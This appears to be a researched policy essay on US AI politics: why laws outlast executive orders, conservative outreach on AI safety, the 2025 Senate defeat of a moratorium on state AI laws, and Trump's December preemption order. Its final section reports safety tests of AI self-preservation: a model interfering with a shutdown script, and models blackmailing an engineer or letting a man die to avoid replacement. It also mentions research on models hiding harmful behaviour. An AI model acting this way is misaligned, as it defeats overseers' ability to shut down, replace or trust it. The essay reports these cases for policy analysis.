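Executive orders are easier to reverse than laws. Biden's AI order lasted less than 15 months because his successor needed only a signature to revoke it. The Affordable Care Act faced just as much opposition and survived. As Ragusa and Birkhead note in *Congress in Reverse*, Republicans held more than fifty symbolic votes against it, then failed to repeal most of it in 2017, when they controlled both chambers and the White House.

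In *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws*, earlier work on more than 130 years of major repeals, Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) found that repeals surge when a united majority returns to power after a long time in the minority, as Republicans did in 1994. They wrote for LSE (2015) that tax laws are among the most likely to be repealed. So a change of power puts laws at risk, even if most survive it. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) argue that a law's durability also depends on conditions when Congress passed it, including whether government was divided and how much the House and Senate disagreed.

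Ragusa predicted in Econlib's *Undoing Past Policies* that Republicans would find it surprisingly difficult to repeal Democratic laws after their 2024 victory. But in July 2025 they undid much of the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, Biden's main climate law, which had passed without a Republican vote and relied heavily on tax credits. They ended its credits for electric cars and cut short those for wind and solar power, while keeping credits for nuclear power. They did this through the same reconciliation bill that had earlier contained the moratorium on state AI laws.

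For AI, this means the form of a policy matters as much as who voted for it. Money for alignment research would be easy to cut, since Congress decides on most such spending every year. A legal duty on developers to test their models would be much harder to undo, because reconciliation could not easily remove it and a normal repeal would need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster. The filibuster would also make the duty hard to pass, and a hostile administration could still decline to enforce it.

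### What climate policy teaches

Climate change is the usual cautionary example of an issue becoming tied to party identity. In 2003 the Republican senator John McCain forced a vote on a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions, which he had written with the Democrat Joe Lieberman, and in 2008 he ran for president promising such a cap. Eight House Republicans voted for a similar bill in 2009, but it died in the Senate. In 2022 no Republican in either chamber voted for the Inflation Reduction Act, although it mostly paid companies and households to cut emissions and put few limits on them. The parties moved apart over those years even as the scientific evidence grew stronger.

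This history is what one would expect if party identity makes people less responsive to evidence, but other causes contributed. The 2026 essay *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* points out that climate campaigners had a nearly universal message, with appeals to everyone's children and even polar bears. It identifies two reasons why the message failed to keep Republican support. Industries that stood to lose money spent heavily to portray climate as a left-wing cause, and the left already liked the proposed remedies (regulation, international agreements, limits on business). Activists then made this worse by also campaigning on unrelated causes.

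AI safety has both of these problems. Some of the richest companies in the world stand to lose from strict rules, and a conservative who hears "regulate technology companies" and "sign a treaty" may think he has heard these proposals before. Better wording cannot remove either problem, so the essay recommends recruiting champions in both parties and keeping safety organizations out of unrelated politics. An earlier essay, *Preventing AI Safety Politicization*, similarly recommends that no group become the symbolic owner of the subject and that statements come from people across the political spectrum.

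Environmental policy also includes a more hopeful case. In 1990 large majorities of both parties passed amendments to the Clean Air Act that President George H. W. Bush, a Republican, had proposed and later signed. The amendments, which are still in force, strictly capped the total pollution causing acid rain but let companies trade permits, so conservatives could support the method as well as the goal. Nobody has yet found an equally natural conservative method for controlling superintelligence, though export controls and liability for damage have some of the same appeal.

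Experiments on party cues can separate the effect of identity from these other causes better than any single historical case can. In late 2024, AI was a new political issue and most Republicans had not committed to a position. That was probably reason enough to engage them then, because persuading people who have no position is easier than asking them to abandon one in public.

### Messengers and missing arguments

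AE Studio's evidence that conservatives trust other conservatives comes mainly from its own meetings. It says lawmakers were receptive because its staff approached them as genuine fellow conservatives. That may be true, but no progressive group gave the same briefing to the same people, so the lawmakers may have been responding mainly to the content. The centrist commenter offers some independent support. He wrote that listeners find it hard to tell when a political opponent is trying to trick them, and that a conservative speaker eases that suspicion. He was still not convinced that AI was dangerous, partly because he thought it clearly lacked ability, a judgment that now looks wrong.

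Climate policy shows that a trusted messenger can sometimes do little. Bob Inglis, a conservative Republican congressman from South Carolina, came to accept climate science and proposed a carbon tax. In 2010 he lost his primary by a huge margin. Climate was not the only cause, since he had also voted for the unpopular bank bailout, but his long conservative record did not save him. McCain had far more standing and could not keep his party with him on climate either. A conservative messenger can get a hearing, which is valuable when most legislators have not thought about the subject, but he cannot protect them from donors or primary voters who want the opposite.

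Two examples support the claim about missed arguments. The commenter's question about whom AI obeys is a serious alignment question, and a conservative is likely to raise it because he expects the developers' values to differ from his own. Conservative lawyers also saw early that Biden's reporting rule had a weak legal basis. AE Studio compares the shortage of conservatives to similar problems in academia and expects it to matter more as both communities move into policy advocacy.

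Political variety would not remove every blind spot. The same survey found that alignment researchers wrongly thought most of their colleagues expected AGI within five years, a mistake with no obvious connection to party. The premise is also stronger for policy than for technical work, since nobody can judge whether an experiment was sound from how the researcher votes.

Commenters disagreed about why there were so few conservatives. Some blamed the hostility to religion in LessWrong's early years, and others blamed its more recent norms about transgender people's pronouns. Either would make recruitment harder, because conservatives would also have to want to stay.

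### What a broad coalition can cost

A law written to win broad support can end up weak. Romney's 2024 bill left out loss of control, so it would have done little about alignment, and it failed to pass even though it was narrow. The Clean Air Act amendments show that a law can be both popular and strict, but a coalition whose members fear different things will usually find it easiest to agree on the mildest measure.

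Allies may also disagree about what AI is. In the comments on *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, one reader called the movement's lack of warmth toward the left one of its biggest missed opportunities. He argued that the left already wanted to restrain AI companies, while the right's talk of beating China mostly served an arms race. The essay's author replied that much of the left thinks AI is a scam and so doesn't accept that it will transform the world. A populist conservative may accept that and still care mainly about jobs. Such allies would struggle to agree on what a testing agency should look for.

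The China framing also has a risk. AE Studio's message to conservatives was that victory requires control, but a listener can accept the goal of victory and ignore the need for control. In *The Real Sycophancy Problem*, Leicht gives an example from May 2025, when the Trump administration scrapped Biden's rule limiting the export of advanced AI chips and opened the way for large sales to the Middle East. Officials justified the decision with the same language about winning the AI race that AI policy groups had been repeating for months, although most of those groups opposed it. Leicht doesn't claim that the groups caused the decision, but he thinks they made it easier to defend.

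One commenter on AE Studio's post offered a better version of the China argument. The commenter noted that Reagan negotiated arms control with the Soviet Union, and argued that a Republican can sign an agreement with a rival if it serves American interests and has a reliable way to check compliance. This version still appeals to strength, but it doesn't assume that the only way to respond to a race is to develop AI faster.

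Leicht makes the fullest case against courting one party. He argues that political operatives notice when a group that spent years asking for regulation suddenly adopts "America First" language, and that the group then loses its credibility as a neutral expert. To win real trust on the right, it has to make concessions that Democrats will remember. He thinks advocates will most likely fail to persuade Republicans while sounding so right-wing that Democrats reject them too, which he considers the worst outcome.

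The reaction to a speech the following year shows how this can happen. In *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week*, Geoffrey Miller (2025) told LessWrong readers how he had tried to win over the right. Kaj Sotala, a commenter who had expected to approve strongly, complained that Miller spent much of the talk demonizing people who build AI when he could have looked for common ground.

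AE Studio had anticipated part of Leicht's objection. It warned against feigning allegiance and asked for "genuine conservatives" to do the explaining. Leicht accepts that some AI policies fit Republican priorities naturally, including security against China and protection for American workers, so the two positions are closer than they look. But AE Studio's advice is hard to follow, because its own survey found only six conservatives among about 375 people.

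They disagree mainly about timing. AE Studio thought the decisive years would fall under Trump, which makes the reaction of a later Democratic government a secondary problem. Leicht expects plenty of AI policy to be left to make after 2028, even if very advanced systems arrive by then, though he grants that someone who expects AI to improve itself rapidly could reasonably dismiss most of his argument. He also warned in 2025 that Republicans might well lose the midterms, in which case advocates who had given up on the Democrats would have to return to them after only two years.

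### How to tell whether politicians take alignment seriously

AE Studio described lawmakers who suddenly became alarmed. Alarm in a private meeting is hard to verify and may soon be forgotten, so a claim that politicians take alignment seriously needs evidence that outsiders can check, and four kinds would be enough.

| Evidence | What would count | What would not | Position in late 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
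| Money | Federal funds reserved for research on aligning and controlling AI | General AI research, chips or data centers | Small grant programs |
| Testing powers | Legal authority to examine frontier models before release, including for loss of control | Tests that a company may refuse | An institute that relied on voluntary agreements |
| Binding duties | Legal requirements on developers, with penalties | Pledges, or a framework that never becomes a bill | A reporting rule that Republicans had promised to repeal |
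| Leaders' statements | A clear statement that people could lose control of AI, with a proposed response | Complaints about bias, jobs or chatbots | A few senators, most of them concerned with misuse |

Statements are the easiest to make and to take back, but they matter because voters and junior legislators follow them. Research funding is a better sign of commitment if one checks what it funds, because a safety project could easily turn into a capabilities project. The amount also matters. The original Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or around $30 billion in today's money, and federal spending on alignment in 2024 was far less than that.

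Binding duties are the most convincing evidence because they are the hardest to obtain. They force politicians to choose between addressing the risk and pleasing a powerful industry, a choice that AE Studio's pitch had let Republicans avoid. A duty could pass on Democratic votes alone, so the test of conservative support is how many Republicans sponsor or vote for it, and how many still back it when the president or a large donor objects.

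## 2025: the Republican revolt against a ban on state AI laws

In 2025, Congress voted on a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing nearly all AI laws, including duties such as model testing, before a federal law existed. It never voted on whether AI developers should have to test their models. The moratorium began with support from Republican leaders in both chambers and the White House, but it failed because other Republicans turned against it.

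### How the ban reached the Senate

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a ban on state AI laws in 2024, and Cruz raised the idea at a Senate hearing in May 2025. Altman, who had agreed with Graham about licensing two years earlier, told Cruz it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 different sets of rules, PBS reported.

On May 11, Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released his part of the reconciliation bill, which included a ten-year ban on state AI laws, according to Hendrix's *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025). Three days later, the committee rejected an amendment to remove the ban, then approved the text 30-24 along party lines, The Markup (2025) reported.

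To satisfy the Byrd rule, supporters needed a budget reason for the ban. Obernolte told the committee that the ban would protect $500 million the bill gave the Commerce Department to modernize federal computer systems with AI. The argument was weak, and Inside Global Tech (2025) said the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, might well reject it.

The House passed the whole bill 215-214 in May, according to Route Fifty's *House-passed budget bill includes state AI moratorium* (2025). Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for it, but on June 3 she announced that she had not known about the ban, which took up two pages of the 940-page bill, and that she would vote no if the Senate sent the bill back with the ban in it. If she had voted no the first time, the bill would have failed by one vote.

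Cruz rewrote the ban to meet the Byrd rule. Under his version, states that wanted a share of a $500 million AI infrastructure fund would have to stop enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Cantwell said a loophole would put all $42 billion of federal broadband money at risk, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). On June 27 the parliamentarian ruled that the provision could stay if the condition applied only to the $500 million. That is an average of $10 million per state, so a large state might have turned down the money and kept its laws. The Senate version was therefore much weaker than the House version, but opponents fought it just as hard.

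### Governors, a Texas senator and three Republican votes

On the day of that ruling, Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other Republican governors asked congressional leaders to remove the provision. Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025) lists the signers, who included Brian Kemp of Georgia and Spencer Cox of Utah but not the governors of Texas or Florida. The signers supported the rest of the bill and Trump's "vision of American AI dominance", but would not give up their states' power to protect citizens from misuse of AI. They cited ordinary consumer laws, such as Utah's requirement that companies tell people when they are dealing with an AI.

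On June 30, Angela Paxton wrote to Texas's US senators, Cruz and John Cornyn, to defend a new state law that forbids using AI to encourage self-harm or build a social credit system. The law also gives companies a supervised space to experiment. She had a political reason to embarrass Cornyn, because her husband, state attorney general Ken Paxton, was running against him in the Republican primary (The Dallas Express, 2025). But she kept making the same argument in November and December, when the White House opposed it.

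In the Senate, Hawley promised an amendment to remove the ban if nobody took it out earlier. The Hill's *AI moratorium sparks GOP battle over states' rights* (2025) reported that he talked about jobs and said he was for AI only "if it's good for the people". Rand Paul of Kentucky disliked the federal government telling states what they could do. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin agreed with Paul and told reporters he had no faith in Washington's ability to write AI laws, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI provision in ‘big, beautiful bill’ splits Republicans*.

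These three and the 47 members of the minority had 50 votes, one short of the majority needed to remove the provision. The fourth Republican likely to vote for removal was Marsha Blackburn, who wanted to protect Tennessee's musicians from AI copies of their voices.

### The five-year compromise

On Sunday, June 29, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a shorter moratorium. It would last five years and exempt state laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names, images and likenesses, Axios (2025) reported. Blackburn also hoped the deal would make Cruz more likely to advance her Kids Online Safety Act. R Street supported the compromise. The deal addressed Blackburn's stated objections and would have left her with little reason to vote against the ban.

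The problem was a condition on the exemptions. They covered a state law only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. An AI company could have argued in court that a strict child-safety law did exactly that. LawAI, a legal research group, published an analysis on Sunday night suggesting that the text might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about, and advocacy groups sent it to Senate leaders the next day, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*

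Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer who runs the Article III Project, called Bannon on Monday morning and told him the compromise was worse than the original. They spent hours on Bannon's *War Room* show attacking the compromise as an "AI amnesty", and by Davis's count 3,000 listeners contacted senators 9,000 times. Bannon also called Blackburn and promised her his audience's support if she withdrew from the deal. She did so that evening and filed an amendment with Cantwell to strike the provision. Susan Collins, a moderate Republican from Maine, joined them. This account comes from Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, which relies heavily on interviews with Davis and Bannon.

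Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had persuaded her, but Republican staff and lobbyists credited him and Davis, as did a lobbyist for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. The two explanations can both be right, since LawAI had found a real flaw in the text and the populists made it politically risky for Blackburn to overlook it.

Davis had also asked Trump's staff to keep the president out of it. Lobbyists expected a statement from Trump at 1 a.m., but none came. At about 4 a.m. on July 1 the Senate voted 99-1 to remove the moratorium. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had just announced his retirement, cast the only vote to keep it.

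### The reasons Republicans gave

The table gives a rough count of the reasons offered by the nine leading conservative opponents of the ban. They are Greene, Paxton, Hawley, Paul, Johnson, Blackburn, Bannon, Davis and the 17 governors, who are counted as one opponent. Most gave more than one reason.

| Reason | Who gave it | Typical argument |
|---|---|---|
| States' rights | Greene, the governors, Paxton, Paul, Johnson, Blackburn | Congress should not stop states from acting, especially when it has passed nothing itself |
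| Child safety | The governors, Paxton, Hawley, Blackburn, Davis | States need to ban AI-made sexual images of children and restrain harmful chatbots |
| Distrust of technology companies | Paxton, Blackburn, Bannon, Davis | The ban would free from state law the companies that censor conservatives and take creators' work |
| Loss of control or wider catastrophe | Greene | Even the people who build AI do not know what it will do |

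Only Greene gave a reason of the last kind. She told The Daily Signal that AI's creators "don't know if AI will kill us all", according to Caldwell's *Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025). In her June 3 post, she also wrote that experts had no idea what AI might be capable of. These remarks are closer to a general fear of the unknown than to an argument about control, and she put far more weight on federalism. MeriTalk reported that at a House hearing on June 5 she talked mostly about jobs in Georgia, and called herself "pro-humanity" and against transhumanism.

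A week after the vote, Blackburn explained her reasons in full in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (2025). She listed copyright, voice cloning, sexual abuse images and North Dakota's law against stalking people with robots, but not loss of control.

The count may understate how many opponents privately worried about catastrophe, since people in a political fight use the arguments they expect to work. The Alliance for Secure AI, a Texas nonprofit that worries about catastrophe, planned advertisements reminding conservative viewers that Cruz and others had warned about superhuman AI "going rogue". But when its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, spoke to The Texas Tribune, he argued that states had a compelling interest in protecting their citizens and could test laws for the whole country.

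Sacks said the moratorium would help prevent "AI Doomerism", which he called a dominant strain of the American and European left, according to Axios (2025). At least one leading supporter therefore wanted the moratorium partly because it would block state laws about extreme risks, while almost no Republican opponent mentioned those laws.

### Why 99-1 overstates the agreement

At least five Republican senators (Hawley, Paul, Johnson, Blackburn and Collins) had publicly opposed the provision before the vote. Their votes and those of all 47 members of the minority were enough to remove it. When the other 47 Republicans voted for removal, the result was no longer in doubt, and they had no reason to go on record supporting something their governors and many of their voters disliked. Even Cruz voted against his own provision. He conceded that many senators would have preferred not to take a position,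 according to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*.

Some of them were undecided about two weeks earlier. Kennedy was still listening to both sides. Cornyn was concerned about the effect on Texas law but doubted that Congress could write federal rules that kept up with the technology. Others had supported the five-year version over the weekend, and a small change in wording might have saved it.

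Republicans could also oppose the ban without defying the president. Speaker Mike Johnson said in early June that Trump supported the ban, and Cruz said Trump supported the compromise, but Trump did not publicly ask senators for their votes. Vance said he "can go both ways", because he did not want California's progressives to control AI but wanted to protect Nashville's artists. If Trump had insisted, several of the 47 would probably have held firm, and Blackburn would have had a harder choice.

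The senators who voted yes also disagreed about what should come next. Ron Johnson wanted no federal standard, while Blackburn wanted Congress to override state laws once it had passed her bills on children and creators. Neither position implies support for making developers test their most capable models. Transformer called the result a victory for "anti-tech groups" more than for AI safety, and guessed that a ban covering only laws about extreme risks would have passed.

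That guess fits the vote count. If the ban had exempted child-safety and likeness laws, Blackburn would probably have accepted it, and Hawley, Paul and Johnson would have been one vote short again. But the guess is less certain than the count suggests, because Collins might still have supplied that vote, and the governors' argument about state power would have applied to any ban.

The vote showed that a provision backed by the AI industry and Republican leaders could become too unpopular on the right for Republican senators to defend. AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) reported that Thierer, who had first proposed the moratorium, blamed "the animus surrounding Big Tech" among Republicans. Anthropic's Amodei had also opposed the moratorium, in an article about the dangers of advanced AI, but the Republicans who decided the matter were mostly acting on complaints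 they had made about social media for years.

### The case for one national standard

The moratorium was defeated, but its supporters had a substantial argument. By the Transparency Coalition's count, legislators in 45 states had considered nearly 600 draft AI bills in the first months of 2025. A company sells the same model in every state, so if state rules differ, it has to build several versions or follow the strictest rule everywhere. Google or OpenAI can pay lawyers to deal with this, but a startup may not be able to. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the American Innovators Network, a startup group, both made this point in statements collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*.

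Conservatives can also use this reasoning to answer the states' rights argument. If a large state such as California writes the strictest rule and companies apply it nationally, California's legislature governs Texans who never voted for it. Texas Policy Research's *Why Texas Should Welcome a Federal Pause on State AI Laws* adds that red states can overregulate too. Using state budget figures, it estimates that the law Paxton was defending would cost Texas about $25 million over two years and require 20 new employees.

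Speaker Johnson defended the ban on national security grounds, saying the United States could fall behind China if Democratic states "smother" AI with rules. He also noted that states would keep their criminal laws and any law that applies to everyone, so fraud committed with AI would remain illegal. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute thought a temporary pause on state AI laws would give Congress time to write careful rules based on evidence.

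The argument is strongest for frontier models. A model that escapes control or helps someone make a weapon would endanger people beyond the state where its developer is based, and the federal government has classified intelligence and weapons experts that no state can match.

The weakness of the proposed ban in 2025 was that Congress had no standard ready to replace the state laws. Greene asked whether she was supposed to destroy federalism on the promise of a bill she had not yet read. Expert witnesses at her hearing generally agreed that a patchwork of state laws could limit innovation, but they could not predict what rules AI would need in ten years, which made a ten-year freeze hard to justify. Eric Lucero, a Republican legislator in Minnesota, noted that many other industries already deal with different state and local rules. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, compared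 the moratorium to free trade agreements, which he said also put innovation before everything else and "had consequences for the American people".

Many opponents would have accepted a different deal. Paxton told AP that she wanted limited federal rules on national security and interstate commerce, with states free to handle the rest. She and Blackburn mainly wanted federal protections in place before giving up state ones. Paul and Ron Johnson objected to federal control itself, so a better federal bill might not have won them over.

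### The defense bill

Within days of the vote, Guthrie said he would look for another way to pass preemption. In November, House Republican leaders considered adding it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense policy bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so members are under pressure to accept a provision they dislike for the sake of the rest. But unlike a reconciliation bill, it would have needed Democratic votes in the Senate.

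Trump publicly supported preemption this time, so the episode tests Republican independence better than the July vote did. Hawley, Greene and Sanders still objected. UnHerd (2025) reported that Bannon, Paul and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida did too. In early December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise confirmed that negotiators had left preemption out. Neither chamber voted on it separately, so it is unclear how many Republicans would have voted against the president's position.

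In Texas, Paxton organized another letter to Cruz and Cornyn in November. Nine Republican state senators, including her, and seven Democrats signed it, according to Route Fifty's *Texas lawmakers from both parties oppose Trump’s order targeting state AI laws* (2025). The letter still emphasized child safety and technology companies, but it also warned of rapid advances toward artificial general intelligence and of cyberattacks by foreign adversaries. Paxton's June letter had mentioned only an "imminent AI revolution". The November letter did not claim that people could lose control of AI, but it came closer to that claim than nearly anything Republican opponents had said in the summer.

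### Trump's December order

Having failed twice in Congress, the administration turned to an executive order, which Trump signed on December 11. The Center for AI Safety's *Trump’s preemption executive order* sets out the indirect methods the order uses, since it cannot cancel state laws itself:

- The attorney general forms a task force to sue states over AI laws that may violate the Constitution, for example its protection of free speech, or conflict with federal law.
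- The Commerce Department identifies states with offending laws and declares them ineligible for certain federal broadband money. Other agencies look for grants they could use in the same way.
- The Federal Communications Commission considers a national rule on what AI developers must disclose, and the Federal Trade Commission explains when a state law that makes AI alter truthful outputs conflicts with the federal ban on deceptive business practices.
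- White House advisers draft a law for Congress that would override conflicting state rules.

Each method depends on the courts or Congress. The task force has to persuade judges, and withholding money is lawful only if Congress has given agencies that discretion. States could argue that Congress has not, because in July the Senate removed a provision tying federal money to state AI laws. Only the draft law could settle the matter, and it would need 60 votes in the Senate.

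The planned law would spare state rules on child safety, AI infrastructure and states' own use of AI. These exemptions addressed the most common Republican complaint from the summer, but the plan did not exempt state laws about catastrophic risk. One such bill, then awaiting the governor's signature in New York, would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. With its exemptions, the plan closely resembled the kind of preemption that Transformer had guessed in July would pass.

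The Center for AI Safety, which wants stronger rules, doubted that the state campaigns had been worth it. It pointed out that ambitious bills had taken a year of political effort, mostly ended in vetoes or diluted laws, and hardened opposition from industry and the White House. Even the diluted laws, however, were more than Congress had produced.

The day after Trump signed the order, Paxton wrote that Texas should continue to protect children, consumers, privacy and infrastructure until there was meaningful federal legislation, and that "We can't be handcuffed by the federal government" (Fox 4, *Some Texas lawmakers stand against Trump executive order targeting state AI laws*). Legislators in several other Republican states went ahead with AI bills in 2026. Hawley also kept opposing preemption, unlike many Republicans in Congress. In January he told Axios that Republicans needed to be the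 party that stood with working people and children (*Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy*, 2026).

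## 2025: op-eds and business figures warn of losing control of AI

On June 1, 2025, a month before the Senate removed the moratorium, the Wall Street Journal published *AI Is Learning to Escape Human Control*, an opinion article by Judd Rosenblatt, the chief executive of AE Studio. AE Studio had spent much of 2024 privately briefing Republican lawmakers. The Journal's opinion pages lean conservative, and many executives and investors read them, so Rosenblatt was now making a similar case to the people those lawmakers listen to.

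### Three ways to present the danger

Rosenblatt began by writing that an AI model "rewrote its own code to avoid being shut down". According to The New American's *AI Is Already Rebelling*, Palisade Research had given OpenAI's o3 model a script containing a shutdown trigger, and the model interfered with the script and kept running. Rosenblatt also cited a test in which a model tried to blackmail an engineer.

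His opening line overstates the Palisade result. The model changed a script that the testers had put on the computer it was using, not the model itself. The test also doesn't show why the model did this. A model trained to finish tasks may disable a shutdown command simply because the command is in the way, without anything like a wish to survive. Either way, a person trying to switch the system off has the same problem.

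Later that month, Rosenblatt and his colleague Cameron Berg published a second article in the Journal, *The Monster Inside ChatGPT*. They had given one of OpenAI's models a little extra training on flawed computer code, after which it produced hostile statements on unrelated subjects. Academic researchers had already found this effect, and OpenAI reproduced it by training a model to give bad advice about car maintenance, so the result is solid. But the headline is misleading, because the hostile statements appear only after someone retrains the model on bad examples, and an ordinary user of ChatGPT would not see them. The experiment is better evidence that developers cannot predict what a small amount of training will do.

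Rosenblatt treated all this as a national opportunity. In a passage quoted in Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, he wrote that getting AI to obey even a shutdown command "remains an unsolved R&D problem" and that the country that moves fastest can take the lead. He wanted America's best researchers and entrepreneurs to work on it with plenty of money. Like AE Studio's earlier pitch to Republicans, his proposal imposed no duties on AI companies. It also served his business, since AE Studio does alignment research and could compete for any new funding. That interest is a stronger reason to scrutinize his remedy than to doubt the test results, because other organizations had produced most of them.

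In a New York Times article on June 5, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and described an internal test of his company's newest model, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. He thought AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, and that "in 10 years, all bets are off", as Fortune (2025) quoted him. A ten-year freeze made little sense on that timetable. He proposed that Congress require AI companies to be open about their safety practices. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Warns 'All Bets Are Off' in 10 Years* (2025) noted that this would write into law what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already did voluntarily. Some Slashdot readers suspected a plan to block competitors.

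Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI addressed a more partisan audience in *Why Conservatives Must Lead on Securing AI*, published in Townhall. He asked whether conservatives could trust Silicon Valley companies with "left-wing leanings", which he accused of censorship and collusion with the Biden administration. He warned that AGI could help those companies and the government build a police state, and that terrorists or hostile countries might use AI to make a bioweapon that kills hundreds of millions of people.

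In each of Steinhauser's examples, people use AI to harm other people. He called AI a threat to humanity but never described a system that its owners cannot stop, even though his organization worries about that risk. He also listed Ron Johnson and Marjorie Taylor Greene among conservatives who had joined the fight for AI safety. Including Johnson was generous, since his objection to the moratorium was about federal power. Steinhauser's approach probably made the subject more familiar to Townhall's readers, but they could agree with his whole column without having an opinion about alignment.

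### The October statement

The Future of Life Institute asked for much more on October 22, 2025, in a statement whose signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. The institute did not ask for a halt to AI in general. In Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, it contrasts superintelligence with controllable tools that solve specific problems in health or energy.

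Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed, as did two evangelical leaders, Walter Kim and Johnnie Moore. Moore's support was notable because he had been one of Trump's earliest backers and advisers, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. (The institute funds Transformer's publisher, as the article discloses.) Moore wanted powerful AI tools to cure diseases, but opposed "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". Almost no Republican opponent of the moratorium had raised this concern about loss of control in the summer.

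The list also included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. The Future of Life Institute later reported almost 65,000 signatures. The American political figures it highlighted, including seven former members of Congress from both parties, were mostly out of office, so they took less risk by signing than a Republican senator would have.

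Reuters' *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) mentioned the conservatives in its headline, and the website of the conservative youth organization Turning Point USA also covered the statement. This coverage is of some use to a movement that had struggled to find conservatives a year earlier.

The statement's brevity made it easy to sign but also exposed it to criticism. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it counterproductive. He argued that a ban would fail unless every country observed it, and that a body strong enough to enforce it worldwide would have essentially unchecked power. He also did not see how research could proceed if superintelligence had to be shown safe first. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed.

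Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people rightly called for an end to child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor" in law. Ball thought child labor was far easier to restrict. He has a point, since an inspector can see a child in a factory, while a regulator would have to judge in advance whether a training run will produce superintelligence. But he objects to a particular way of enforcing a ban. That does not show that building superintelligence would be safe, and people can agree that something is too dangerous to build before they agree on how to stop it.

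### What lawmakers cited

Rosenblatt's first article reached people outside AI policy. WABE, a public radio station in Atlanta, devoted a call-in program to it and mentioned critics who feared it would cause needless panic. The New American, a magazine of the far-right John Birch Society, repeated the article's claims. These are only examples, and nobody seems to have compared the amount of coverage before and after the article to see whether it made a difference.

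No member of Congress appears to have publicly cited either Journal article, but several cited the kind of test the articles described. On June 25, 2025, the House committee on competition with China heard from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy. He described a blackmail test in which Anthropic asked its model Claude Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails (U.S. Congress, 2025). The emails showed that a new system would soon replace the model and that the executive in charge of the change was having an affair. In some runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair. Clark added that models from every major AI company did similar things when tested.

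He also told the committee that this was "an extreme experimental situation" and that Anthropic had not seen such behavior in the real world. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat, then raised a test in which a model could let a man die to avoid being replaced. Clark confirmed that the model had sometimes let him die.

Two Republicans also raised the subject, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions*. Neal Dunn of Florida asked about the blackmail test and about research showing that a model could hide harmful behavior for months. After Clark described how testing might help, Dunn said he was "not sure I feel a lot better". Nathaniel Moran of Texas said that AI systems in effect write their own rules and would soon do their own research. Mark Beall, another witness, spoke directly about superintelligence.

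One policy analyst whom Mowshowitz quotes called the hearing the most serious discussion of AGI that Congress had ever held. Mowshowitz thought most of it was familiar talk about beating China. Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, asked Clark how Anthropic managed conflicts of interest when members of its team had worked for the Biden administration or Open Philanthropy.

The hearing is good evidence that test results can hold a Republican's attention, but it does little to show that op-eds influence what Republicans pay attention to. Anthropic itself had published the blackmail test and many news outlets had reported it, so Dunn could have learned about it from any of them, or from his staff's preparation for a hearing with Anthropic's head of policy. JD Vance had also discussed *AI 2027* in May, before any of these articles came out.

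The moratorium vote is a better test of what the June articles achieved. If they had changed how Republicans thought about AI, opponents of the moratorium would probably have used the articles' arguments by July 1, but hardly any did. Greene said she would not vote for "the development of Skynet", but she was referring to the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films, and she spent more time on states' rights. Bernie Sanders was the only senator who clearly repeated a warning from Amodei that week. He cited Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs to argue that workers should share the gains.

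The administration was moving away from concern about losing control of AI. When it renamed the AI Safety Institute CAISI in June, it told the office to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Transformer reported that the journalist Garrison Lovely had noticed the announcement left out loss of control.

Some later developments that seem to show growing influence have simpler explanations. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their testing bill on September 29, 2025. Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) presents it as a way to track dangers to national security, civil liberties and labor protections. The two senators had been working on AI rules together since 2023, before the 2025 op-eds appeared. Two weeks before introducing the bill, Hawley had held a hearing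 on chatbots and children. The witnesses included Matthew Raine, whose 16-year-old son had killed himself after a chatbot encouraged him and offered to write his suicide note, as Transformer reported. Such testimony probably did more than any laboratory experiment to turn conservatives against AI companies in 2025.

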